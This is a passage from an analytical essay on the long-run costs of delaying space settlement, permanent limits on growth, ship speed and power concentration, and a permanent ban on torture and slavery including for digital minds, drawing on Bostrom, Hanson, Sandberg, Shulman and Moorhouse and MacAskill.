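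On a person-affecting view, it doesn't matter how many lives the Virgo Supercluster could hold. In 2003, Bostrom thought that extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average living person, which would make preventing it very important but not overwhelmingly so. He added that some people alive now might live long enough to benefit from settling space, perhaps because of medical advances that stop ageing. Someone with this view would then want progress to be fast as well as safe, since people who die before space is settled would miss those benefits.

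His 2026 paper puts numbers on this for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone at once, building it now increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

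which is true for any x below about 97%.

The loss from pausing settlement depends on whether the pause also delays this medicine. If it does, the loss is far larger, because 170,000 people die each day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive, which is about 40 million times the share of galaxies lost in the same year. With an 80% chance of survival, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about a year and a half, or only half a year on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. On the total view, the same reduction was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Almost nobody alive today would survive a century's wait, let alone the thousand years that Nesov is willing to accept.

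Bostrom's models also allow for safety research during the wait. He expects this research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the system itself. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. The pause is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If the risk is extreme and research doesn't reduce it, the best plan is never to launch.

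If people get the medicine first and then wait at home, they lose far less from a pause. Dividing the Sun's output equally would give each of them about 48 billion megawatts. At a death rate of 1 in 1,400 per year, 7% of them would die during a century's pause. Only about 6 million of today's 8 billion people would live through a pause of 10,000 years, and none would live through a pause of a million years. They would miss whatever other stars could add to lives that were already very long and rich. Bostrom observed in 2003 that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with much less money, but he thought new technology might make it possible to turn extra resources into greater mental powers and longer lives.

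Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the 2026 calculation because it leaves out what people want for future generations. He also thinks that few people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that other important factors would affect the best date. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom declines to call the paper's perspective the correct moral view, but suggests that it could have a vote in a moral parliament. Such caveats don't satisfy Häggström, since policymakers may adopt the conclusion and ignore the caveats.

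He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. People could reasonably ask for the same before anyone leaves to settle the stars. If a worldwide vote took ten years to organise, we would lose about 36 galaxies by waiting.

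## Permanent limits on growth and on power

Unlike a pause in settlement, which its proponents expect to end, some proposed limits would be permanent. They would restrict how fast the economy grows, how large it becomes, how fast ships travel, or how much any one country or company controls. We would lose a few thousand galaxies under some of these limits and nearly all of them under others, even though the limits can look alike when people adopt them.

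### How fast and how large

In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, transformative AI means AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as now. Suppose people could have had 30% growth but agreed never to exceed 3%. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, a little more than Ord's figure, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶. If power use grows in step with the economy at a yearly rate g, the time until people use all the Sun's output is

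years = ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) / ln(1 + g)

The unlimited economy, growing 30% a year, would reach this level of power in about 117 years, and the limited one, growing 3% a year, in about 1,035. In year 117, the unlimited economy would have 600 billion times as much power as the limited one. But the limited economy would catch up to that level about 920 years later, and in that time only about 3,300 galaxies would move out of reach, fewer than 2 in every 10 million of those reachable today.

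Growth might be much faster than 30%. Shulman (2018), on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, suggests that a robotic economy with plenty of untapped minerals and energy could double in months and would soon run into the limits of the solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe robots that take Mercury apart to build solar collectors and use the collectors' power to dig faster. They assume that the robots start with one square kilometre of panels and take five years to turn rock into working collectors. On these assumptions, the planet is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four, and the available power multiplies by about 3.4 every year.

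None of this changes the loss from a 3% limit very much. The limited economy takes 1,035 years to reach the ceiling, so the limit can't delay it by more than that, even if an unlimited economy would have got there immediately. The table compares different limits with an economy that reaches the ceiling immediately.

| Permanent limit on yearly growth | Years until people use all the Sun's output | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
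|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44 | about 9 parts in a billion |
| 30% | 117 | about 2 parts in 100 million |
| 3% | 1,035 | about 2 parts in 10 million |
| 0.1% | about 30,600 | about 6 parts in a million |
| 0.001% | about 3.1 million | about 0.06% |
| 0% | never | almost all |

The loss is far below 1% even when growth is too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime, but it jumps to almost 100% when growth is zero.

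Permanent limits on growth would sacrifice little future value because exponential growth has to end anyway. Unenumerated's *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) points out that expanding beyond the solar system adds resources only polynomially. If people were already using the Sun's entire output when they set out at nearly the speed of light, a 3% annual limit would hold them back for about 470 years. By then they would have reached about a million stars, and the speed of light would restrict their growth more than the limit did.

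People also don't need to use all of the Sun's output before they leave. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching probes to every reachable galaxy would take at most about six hours of that output. A civilization willing to use 1% of one year's energy for the launches could make them once it used about 7% of the Sun's output. Growing at a 3% annual limit, it would reach that point about 90 years before it used the full output. At a 30% limit, it would reach it about 10 years before.

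The people alive when a growth limit starts are the ones who would feel it. Over 40 years, an economy growing at 30% a year becomes 36,000 times larger, while one growing at 3% becomes three times larger. On a view that counts only people alive today and values each tenfold increase in their wealth equally, the 3% limit takes away almost nine tenths of the value they could have gained.

AI 2040 proposes the best-known limit on growth, though a temporary one. In its scenario, governments cap the total production of robots and computing power at four times the previous year's. The economy still roughly doubles every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

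A reviewer on LessWrong, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, expects the cap to hurt more than that. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots, and a permit for one more costs around $200,000, which the reviewer thinks is too low given how useful the robots would be. The reviewer also sees no natural way to divide the allowance between the United States and China, because a limit per person would shrink China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. A permanent cap would need a permanent way to divide the allowance.

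A limit on the final size of the economy is much worse. Suppose a rule allowed people to use only 1% of the output of each star, forever. If value is linear in resources, L is 99%. If value is bounded and reaches half its maximum at one galaxy, L is only about 5 parts in a billion, because 1% of the endowment is still equivalent to 200 million galaxies. If the halfway point is 10 billion galaxies, L is 97%.

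People could easily adopt such a rule without noticing how much future value it gives up. At 3% growth, humanity wouldn't use 1% of the Sun's output for about 880 years, and until then life would be the same with or without the rule. Even afterwards, a civilization with 1% of every star's output would probably consider itself extremely rich.

The loss also depends on what the rule measures. If it limits only the use of starlight, people could avoid it by feeding matter into black holes. If it lets them use 1% of a star's mass, a black hole would turn that mass into nearly as much energy as the star radiates in its lifetime. They would live about as well as a civilization that collected all the star's light, but L would still be 99%, because without the rule they could have fed the other 99% to the black hole too.

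A size limit that applies only to the Earth is very different, because it would just push growth into space earlier, causing the same short delay as sparing the planet.

### A speed limit for ships

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how far a probe would get if people launched it once and let it coast. The expansion of space slows the probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so a slow launch shortens its reach more than one might expect. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from local materials, and a rocket to stop it at its destination.

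High speeds are difficult because the probe needs a rocket to stop. Stopping 30 grams from 99% of the speed of light takes a probe of about 3 kilograms with an antimatter rocket, but more than a trillion kilograms with a fusion rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each speed with the simplest rocket that can manage it.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Braking rocket | Distance reached (light-years) | Galaxies reached | L compared with 99% |
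|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nuclear fission | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 97% |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 82% |
| 99% | antimatter | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 0 |

These counts are lower than Ord's because they include only bright galaxies, but this makes no difference to the percentages.

Ships could recover some of the loss by stopping to refuel. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that a ship launched at 50% of light speed would get 86% farther if it stopped once every billion years to build up speed again, and one launched at 80% would get 60% farther. If ships stopped often enough to keep a constant speed, the reachable volume would again grow with the cube of that speed. Compared with a limit of 99% of light speed, L would then be about 47% for a limit of 80% and about 87% for a limit of 50%.

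For small reductions in ship speed, the share of galaxies lost is about three times the reduction, so slowing every ship by 1% loses about 3% of the galaxies. That is as much as people would lose by staying at home for 150 million years, and about 160,000 times as much as they would lose from a permanent 3% limit on economic growth.

A speed limit loses no value if nobody could have gone faster anyway. If antimatter rockets are impossible and ships have no other way to brake, such as using a galaxy's magnetic field, 80% of the speed of light may be about the best possible. Armstrong and Sandberg assume fission rockets that work close to their theoretical maximum, and admit that this may be the weakest of their supposedly conservative assumptions. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping finds models like theirs full of complexities.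 He prefers to treat expansion as a growing sphere without assuming any particular technology, because guesses about what advanced civilizations would do tend to hold up poorly over time.

### What racing would waste

The usual reason for limiting speed is to stop settlers from wasting resources in a race. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlement when nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so whoever arrives first owns them. Settlers land at a star, grow a colony, and launch "seeds" towards other stars, some of which die on the way. Hanson assumes that settlers vary in what they want, that colonies decide for themselves, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

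Call the number of seeds each colony launches N, and the number it has to launch for one to survive A. If N/A were 2 at the front, the number of settlers there would double with each generation. Some of them could then leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, and they would still more than replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until nobody can go any faster without dying out, which happens when

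N / A = 1

On average, only one seed from each star then survives to settle another. The colony has used everything else it produced to get that seed there quickly. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves charcoal. Settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations, because they have inherited the preferences that kept their ancestors at the front.

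Even if Hanson is right, the waste might not be total. Starlight and thin clouds of gas can't support fast growth, so racing settlers would leave most of them alone. Hanson uses this to explain how a wave of settlers could have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious signs. Slower settlers might later make good use of what was left. He lists these slower waves as perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis.

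Sandberg is more doubtful about the waste. Hanson's settlers travel in short hops, so there are many generations for selection to work on. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight from the home system to distant galaxies, and could reach nearly every star in two or three generations. Sandberg also shows how quickly extra fuel stops being useful. Suppose a group turns a fraction f of its mass into probes, and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The highest speed it can reach, as a share of light speed, is

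v = √(1 − f²)

Using half the mass as fuel gives 87% of light speed, using 90% gives 99.5%, and using 99% gives 99.995%. Over 10 billion light-years, raising the fuel share from 90% to 99% gets probes there about 50 million years earlier but leaves only a tenth as many of them. Sandberg estimates that to reach the highest speeds, a civilization would have to harvest a region around its home only a few hundred times as wide as it needs for a moderate speed. That region is still tiny compared with the one it can settle.

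He thinks racers would use up large amounts of resources only in a few cases. For instance, two groups already at top speed might launch huge numbers of probes, hoping that one would get through first. But he warns that nobody can enforce an agreement once settlers are far apart, so bad rules at the start could cause major waste.

If racing would waste a fraction w of everything within reach, and a speed limit would prevent all of that waste, the limit is worthwhile only if w is greater than L, the fraction that the limit itself loses. An 80% limit would have to prevent the loss of about 47% of the endowment, while a limit that slowed ships by 1% would have to prevent the loss of only 3%.

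In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the economist Hanson put at least a 5% chance on a similar set of assumptions applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. If those descendants waste everything they reach and the rest waste nothing, these minimum figures give an expected waste of 0.25%, which would justify slowing ships by less than a tenth of 1%. Hanson's figures are lower bounds, so the expected waste could be much higher, but it would have to be far higher to justify a limit of 80%.

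Racing can also push people to leave too early. Sandberg calculates that if better engines are coming, it is worth waiting d years for them whenever

D/v₁ − D/v₂ > d

where D is the distance, and v₁ and v₂ are the old and new speeds. Over a billion light-years, even one extra billionth of light speed is worth a year's wait. Competitors may not wait, particularly a weaker group that can win only by surprise. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, apparently Hanson himself, agreed that a race for the cosmic commons probably makes settlement too fast. The commenter thought it was harder to tell on ordinary frontiers, where innovation and infrastructure matter more.

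In Hanson's model, settlers also don't leave in earnest until growth at home slows, because until then staying produces more seeds later. A permanent limit on growth could therefore make settlers leave sooner, shortening the delay that the limit causes.

Anyone enforcing a speed limit would have trouble catching cheats. In a 1998 email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson pointed out that a cheat who has got ahead is by definition moving faster than the other settlers. He thought the resources needed to catch the cheat would rise roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. This is why Forethought would put the enforcer on the ship before launch.

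A speed limit is also a clumsy way to prevent racing. Hanson's race occurs because the first to arrive owns the star. If people agreed in advance who owned each galaxy and could enforce the agreement, nobody would gain by arriving earlier than necessary, and ships could still travel fast enough to reach the most distant galaxies.

### Limiting any one actor's share

A cap on power would forbid any country, company or person from controlling more than a set share of the world's resources. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world* argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour soon becomes worthless and whoever can pay for the most computing gets the greatest intelligence. *How to make the future better* adds that even a democracy that came to dominate the world could well become autocratic once its government no longer needed people's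 work or military service. It also warns that a country could use unclaimed resources in space to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, if the power from the collectors grows by a factor of 3.4 each year, someone who starts a year earlier has 3.4 times as much power as a rival until the growth stops. With a two-year lead, the ratio is nearly 12.

A cap could slow growth in several ways. Suppose an economy produces more when one organisation runs it, because of economies of scale. If output is proportional to size to the power 1 + α, splitting one organisation into n equal parts multiplies total output by

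n^(−α)

With four parts and an α of 0.1, output falls by 13%. That is a real loss to people at the time, but 3% growth makes up for it in less than five years. If the split also slowed research and cut economic growth from 30% to 29%, people would reach the Sun's full output about three and a half years later.

The cap can also limit the growth of the whole economy. Suppose nobody may control more than 25% of the world's output. A company that starts with 10% and grows at 30% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%, will reach the cap in less than five years. It then has to slow to 3%, split up, or help the others grow faster by selling them its technology. If it just slows down, the effect is close to that of a permanent 3% limit on growth, which delays the use of the whole Sun by roughly 900 years. If it sells its technology, the cap may hardly slow growth. The loss therefore depends on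 whether the law lets a company near the cap share its technology or treats every such deal as an illegal merger.

These losses all end when growth does. A blocked merger between two galaxies would probably matter little, since economies of scale depend on trade and communication, and most galaxies will eventually lose contact with each other. Monitoring, however, never stops. If enforcing the cap used 1% of all resources forever, L would be 1% on a linear view, the same loss as from a delay of 50 million years. Someone designing a cap should therefore worry much more about the resources its enforcers will use in a billion years than about the efficiency of companies in its first century.

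The benefits of a cap could easily outweigh the value lost. If the cap lowers the value of every good future by 1%, it has to raise the chance of avoiding a worthless future from 80% to a little under 81% to make up for that loss. A small reduction in the risk of permanent dictatorship could be enough, if the dictatorship would be worth about as little as extinction.

However, a cap wouldn't by itself lead to an equal division of space. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and know each other's plans. The group with more resources can send probes of the same mass to all the same galaxies slightly faster, and so take everything. If first arrival gives ownership, a group with 26% of the resources could shut out a group with 24%, even though both are under a cap of 30%.

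A weaker group could still win through better strategy. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies directly to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its weaker rival would need 361 years to fly there directly, but can arrive after 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and then uses the resources it has gathered to travel faster. This works only if the rival spends 7 to 40 years gathering resources and the stronger group doesn't do the same.

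### When small burdens compound

Any of these guarantees could fail if some people adopt it and their rivals don't. Suppose a floor reduces growth from 10% a year to 9%, perhaps because people spend resources on a guaranteed income that they would otherwise have invested. After 1,000 years, the ratio between the two economies is

(1.10 / 1.09)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9,000

A group that started out equal would have about one nine-thousandth of its rival's resources, so the guarantee would last only as long as the rival allowed it. If this is right, even a floor that uses few resources could leave a group unable to defend the guarantee, because any lasting disadvantage eventually becomes large.

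The 1,000-year figure ignores physical limits. An economy growing at 10% for that long would need about 100 million times as much power as all the stars within reach produce. If the two groups share the solar system and start with equal resources, they will be using all of the Sun's output after about 330 years, and the slower group will have about 5% of it. That is a bad result, but much better than one nine-thousandth. Faster growth leaves less time for the gap to open. If one group grows by 100% a year and the other by 99%, they reach the limit after about 44 years, and the slower group still has about 44% of the total.

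Beyond the solar system, arriving first matters most. In Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman imagines two civilizations that start expanding from nearby stars. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people who have rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. He argues that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well, because they can also expand at nearly full speed and wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies.

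The Eudaimonians' probes only need to carry an instruction to do this. Shulman reasons that a probe already needs so much data to navigate and build things that the extra instructions might increase that data by one part in a billion. Because data is a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind and would arrive less than four days late. Chance differences in the distances between stars or in collisions with dust would affect arrival times far more.

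Even a disadvantage this small would decide the outcome over a long enough distance. Shulman replies that the distance is too short, because the expansion of space limits everyone to galaxies within some billions of light-years. He also thinks that digital probes could avoid the drift in values that Hanson's selection depends on, because they can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors. As the universe fills up, there are fewer places left to race to, so the Eudaimonians can stop using up resources for speed well before they reach the last ones.

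In a comment on the post, Hanson accepted that this could work for a civilization that controlled a large fraction of the frontier at the start, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human.

Another reader asked whether settlers could defend the stars they had taken. If not, they would have to spend everything on weapons. Sandberg suggests that defence could be easy because a group that can turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy its resources instead of surrendering them, so an invader would use up resources and gain none. This threat wouldn't deter an invader that wants something else, such as the defenders' deaths. Shulman thinks the distances between stars also protect settlers, who could use their resources quickly before anyone arrived. He concedes that the need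 for defence could interfere with plans that take trillions of years, such as saving energy until the universe is colder.

His argument fits some guarantees much better than others. An instruction to reserve a galaxy for each person, or to spend 0.01% of everything on humans, can be carried out after the race is over, but a speed limit applies during the race. A group that obeyed an 80% limit while its rivals travelled at 99% would reach a galaxy 10 billion light-years away more than 2 billion years after them, and find it occupied. A growth limit is almost as harmful to a group that obeys it if its neighbour doesn't. In an empty universe, a group that started 920 years late would lose only a few thousand galaxies, but a rival from the same solar system that left 920 years earlier could take nearly all the reachable galaxies.

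The argument also fails if the race happens before anyone leaves the solar system. A group that is ahead there may be able to conquer the others, and Shulman's small difference in the mass of probes would then be irrelevant. Even with growth rates of 9% and 10%, the faster group ends up with about 20 times as much power. Whether that is enough to win a war depends on how easy defence is without the protection of distance.

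It could fail for cosmological reasons too. If dark energy weakened enough that ships could travel any distance, the Eudaimonians would eventually lose almost everything, even if their handicap were only one in a trillion.

If everyone on Earth accepts a limit before the first launch, the only rivals without it are alien civilizations. Suppose one is expanding towards us, and we would meet it 200 million years after setting out, the earliest date Hanson and colleagues suggest. If a growth limit delayed our departure by 920 years, we would lose about 7 in every million of the galaxies we would otherwise have had.

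## A permanent ban on torture and slavery

A ban on torture and slavery restricts what people may do in the parts of the universe they reach, whereas limits on growth and speed restrict how much of it they reach. The Universal Rights in AI 2040 would impose such a ban on everyone who owned a galaxy.

What people could lose through the ban is an exclusion cost. If r is the value of the best permitted use of resources, relative to the best use of all, then on a linear view

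L = 1 − r

A guaranteed share can't reduce future value by more than the fraction it reserves. A ban uses almost no resources apart from its enforcement, but it applies in every galaxy, so the possible loss has no such limit. If the ban made every galaxy 1% less valuable, the loss would equal giving up 200 million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

### Futures that would keep the ban anyway

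Most people would guess that r is 1, because they would expect the best future to contain no torture. If so, L is zero, but the ban also changes nothing in that future, because people there would behave the same way without it. The ban can only do good in futures where people would otherwise practice torture or slavery.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes three ways suffering could occur on a vast scale. Powerful people or AIs could cause it on purpose. They could also cause it as a side effect of a large project, for instance by building workers that suffer. Or it could happen without anyone acting, as it does among wild animals. A ban on torture and slavery would cover the first case and perhaps the second, but it would not protect animals on a newly settled planet from suffering that nobody inflicts.

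Almost every government condemns slavery today, but this is weak evidence that people would keep a ban without enforcement. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since people took up farming, most have lived in societies with slavery or comparable wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion to *No Easy Eutopia*, adds that many countries gave up slavery because Britain pressed them to. Today's agreement is therefore partly a result of enforcement.

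The table shows how the ban might work out, with invented probabilities that assume humanity survives. Values are fractions of the best feasible future.

| | Would have kept the ban anyway | Would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 9% likely, worth 0.5 with or without the ban | 1% likely, worth 0.5 without the ban and 0.4 with it |
| Poor future | 70% likely, worth 0.03 with or without the ban | 20% likely, worth 0 without the ban and 0.02 with it |

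The ban changes nothing in 79% of these futures. Its expected loss in good futures is 0.001 and its expected gain in poor ones is 0.004, so the expected value of the future rises from 7.1% to 7.4% of the best feasible value. If the poor futures that break the ban had a value of −0.1, which is worse than extinction, the net gain would be nearly eight times as large.

These sums assume the ban holds equally well in good and poor futures, which is unlikely. People in a good future would mostly obey their laws, while a dictator who wanted to torture people would also want to repeal the law against it. If the ban always holds in the good futures, it has to hold in a quarter of the poor ones to break even, or in about 4% of them if they are worse than extinction.

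### Where the best future might break the ban

The ban has an exclusion cost only if some excellent future contains something that the law would count as torture or slavery. Nobody defends ordinary torture as part of such a future. The difficult cases mostly involve digital minds, because people could create and alter them in ways that lawmakers have never had to consider.

A digital person might make a thousand copies of herself, give each an hour's work, and then merge their memories into her own or switch them off. A court might decide that switching off a copy is killing, or that creating someone for a single task is slavery. If the law gave every copy the right to live for a century, each would need about 877,000 times as much computing as it would for an hour, and people would rarely make one.

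How much that would matter depends on the ethics of population size. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if longer lives bring diminishing returns, many short lives are better than a few long ones on a view that adds up all wellbeing. Suppose a life's wellbeing grows with the square root of its length, so that an hour-long life is worth 1 unit and a century-long life 936. The computing for one century-long life could instead run 877,000 hour-long lives, worth 877,000 units in total, so a ban on the short lives would have an L of 99.9%. But some philosophers think that a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds a critical level. If that level is 2 units, each hour-long life makes the world worse by 1 unit, and the ban loses no value.

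A second difficult case is a mind designed to enjoy serving its makers. If only conscious experience matters, such a mind is a success. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the view that owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights rules out "slavery or servitude", and a contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *We May Lose the Exceptionalism of Biological Life* wants that ban to cover artificial general intelligences (AIs with the full range of human abilities).

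The cost depends on which part of the arrangement the law forbids. If it forbids only ownership, people would lose very little, because a mind that was freed and given the right to leave would probably stay. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested enforcing such exit rights. A law against designing anyone to want to serve might rule out Shulman and Bostrom's plan to protect the human share by creating digital minds that want to uphold it. Two permanent guarantees could then conflict, and people might not discover this until they had adopted both.

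Designing digital minds to be content also makes the ban hard to enforce. Forethought observes that many groups won their rights by protesting and persuading people. Chickens can't do that, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. People could build digital minds that never complain, even when their servitude is wrong. Inspectors who relied on complaints would miss such cases, but if they overruled the minds' own reports, they would need another way to tell a contented worker from a slave.

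Suffering can also be part of a good life. People run marathons and choose to have children knowing that it will hurt. Among the questions that AI 2040's space governance supplement leaves open is whether an experience is excusable if it is necessary for a strongly positive life. Suppose the best possible life contains 100 units of good and one unit of agony, and the best life without the agony contains 90 units of good. If a unit of agony counts w times as much as a unit of good, a ban on the agony costs

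L = 1 − 90 / (100 − w)

That is 9% if w is 1, 5% if w is 5, and nothing if w is 10 or more. People who disagree about w will disagree about the ban even if they agree about everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe possible mistakes in both directions. Future decision-makers might permit suffering out of respect for autonomy when the suffering should have weighed far more heavily. A liberal society might also ban its most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or a danger to public order, as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs.

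### Who defines the terms

An Alignment Forum reader welcomed AI 2040's admission that defining the ban might take a superintelligent AI, but objected that AIs able to do that could probably settle most other important questions in philosophy with only slightly more time. The reader suggested that the governments' delegates could simply ask the AIs what an ideal intergalactic civilization would look like, then negotiate a treaty based on the answer. One of the AI Futures Project's writers largely agreed, replying that in practice people should mostly hand these questions over to the AIs, and that the epilogue's rules were an attempt to show concretely what a solution might look like.

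The objection creates a dilemma about when to fix the definitions. If people do so before anyone understands these questions, any mistakes become permanent. If they wait until AIs have answered them, they may no longer need a separate ban, because they could adopt the AIs' answers in full.

But knowing what torture is doesn't stop people from committing it. A ban exists to restrain people who accept the correct theory of suffering and enjoy causing it anyway. The definition also doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Keeping someone in agony for a thousand years for fun will count as torture whatever philosophers decide about merging copies. People could permanently ban the clear cases and leave the disputed ones to later law, in line with the advice in *How to make the future better* to make new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

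The same reader complained that the plan doesn't explain how the AIs became good at philosophy and treats the ability as an automatic result of superintelligence. The project's writer conceded that it might not develop by default and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The scenario gives people many years with AIs of roughly human ability, which might help. If it didn't, the AIs could be confident in wrong definitions, and a permanent ban would apply them in every galaxy.

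Another reader thought the ban was badly defined and far too narrow, because people could ruin large parts of the universe without enslaving or torturing anyone. A defender of the plan suggested adding a rule against brainwashing, but admitted that it would be harder to define. Each added rule prevents some bad futures but could also rule out good ones.

### Why a small restriction might matter

How much value an exclusion gives up depends on how much worse the permitted alternatives are. To test this, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. A moral view is fussy if, by its standards, a mostly great future would be very unlikely (say, less than a 1% chance) in a world where people try no harder than they do now to bring about the best outcome. It is easygoing if such futures would be common.

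They think linear views are fussy because, on these views, a mostly great future has to use most of the resources within reach and use them in almost exactly the best way. The second requirement rests on their guess that a few uses of resources are far better than nearly all the others, just as a few cities are far larger than most. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he really would have. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

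If uses of resources differ this much, a ban that excluded only the best one could lose half of all future value. However, two memories from one life are a poor model of all the possible designs for a mind. The number of designs would be astronomical, and many would differ only slightly from the best one. A ban that excluded the best would probably still permit a similar design, perhaps a copy that merged with its original instead of ending. The loss is large only if the ban also excludes everything similar, as a ban on all short-lived minds would.

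Views that limit how much value humanity can add may not avoid this, because they differ in how they treat bad things. One such view totals the good and the bad separately and limits each total. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star reaches 0.8 of the maximum for good things, and an equally intense dystopia around one star reaches 0.8 of the maximum for bad things. A civilization that filled every other reachable star with happy people but left one to torturers would score about 0.2. With the simple bounded formula, leaving ten stars to torturers lowers the score to about 0.02.

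On this kind of view, a ban on torture is worth almost any exclusion cost, but only if enforcement is nearly perfect. Inspectors would have to find nearly every case of torture across at least 10²¹ stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many people think the worst outcomes are much worse than the best are good, which would make even smaller lapses disastrous.

The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to whatever remains. They find only this kind of view easygoing. A ban then makes almost no difference to the value of any future with a large surplus of happiness, because the happiness elsewhere makes up for the torture. They find the implications hard to accept. A universe with a million galaxies of misery, a million equally happy galaxies and one star system with a common-sense utopia would count as mostly great, but without that star system it would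 be worth no more than extinction.

### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simpler picture, in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety and how people treat digital minds. Doing badly on any one of them then spoils the whole, as chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. With ten factors at 0.9 each, the value is

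0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A future that scores 90% on everything therefore isn't even mostly great. The table compares this multiplicative view with an easygoing view that averages the factors. The table assumes that the best future without the ban would score 1 on all ten factors.

| What the ban does to the best future | L if factors multiply | L if factors average |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers one factor to 0.9 | 10% | 1% |
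| Lowers one factor to 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| Lowers one factor to 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Lowers all ten factors to 0.9 | 65% | 10% |

The loss can be even smaller if scale makes up for quality. On a bounded view with a low limit, making every galaxy 10% less valuable hardly reduces total value, just as losing a tenth of the galaxies would hardly reduce it.

Multiplying the factors also makes ordinary futures much worse than the best one, so a ban can do more good in them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, a quarter of futures are worth more than 0.034, and only one in a thousand reaches 0.48. Suppose a ban keeps one factor, the treatment of digital minds, between 0.5 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. That factor's average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which raises the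 expected value of the future by 40%, while the best possible future loses 10% of its value. A floor can therefore have a substantial L and still greatly raise expected value.

This result depends on the factors being independent, and they probably aren't. A society that would torture digital minds without a ban is likely to do badly on the other factors too. If its other four factors are all 0.2, their product is 0.0016, so even a perfect score on the treatment of digital minds could add at most that much.

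A more basic problem is that the model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so its result can never be negative. A universe full of torture therefore scores no worse than an empty one, which leaves out the main reason for wanting the ban. The model is better suited to estimating how much value a ban might exclude than how much harm it might prevent.

### Whether anyone would aim for the best future

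Even a very narrow target is reachable if people aim for it. Forethought compares the problem to flight. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments moved his estimate closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

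A permanent ban does the most damage in a future where people have worked out what is best and want to do it, because they would recognize that the ban was stopping them. If there is a 5% chance of such a future, and the ban would reduce its value by 40%, the expected loss is about 2% of the best feasible value.

Forethought doubts that most people will converge on the right values and act on them, even with superintelligent advisers. People now agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants will start to build very different worlds, and the gap may widen as they pursue those values further. Today's agreement about torture may be more likely to last than most, since agony is bad on nearly every theory of wellbeing. Agreement about slavery looks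 more fragile in the case of minds that enjoy their work.

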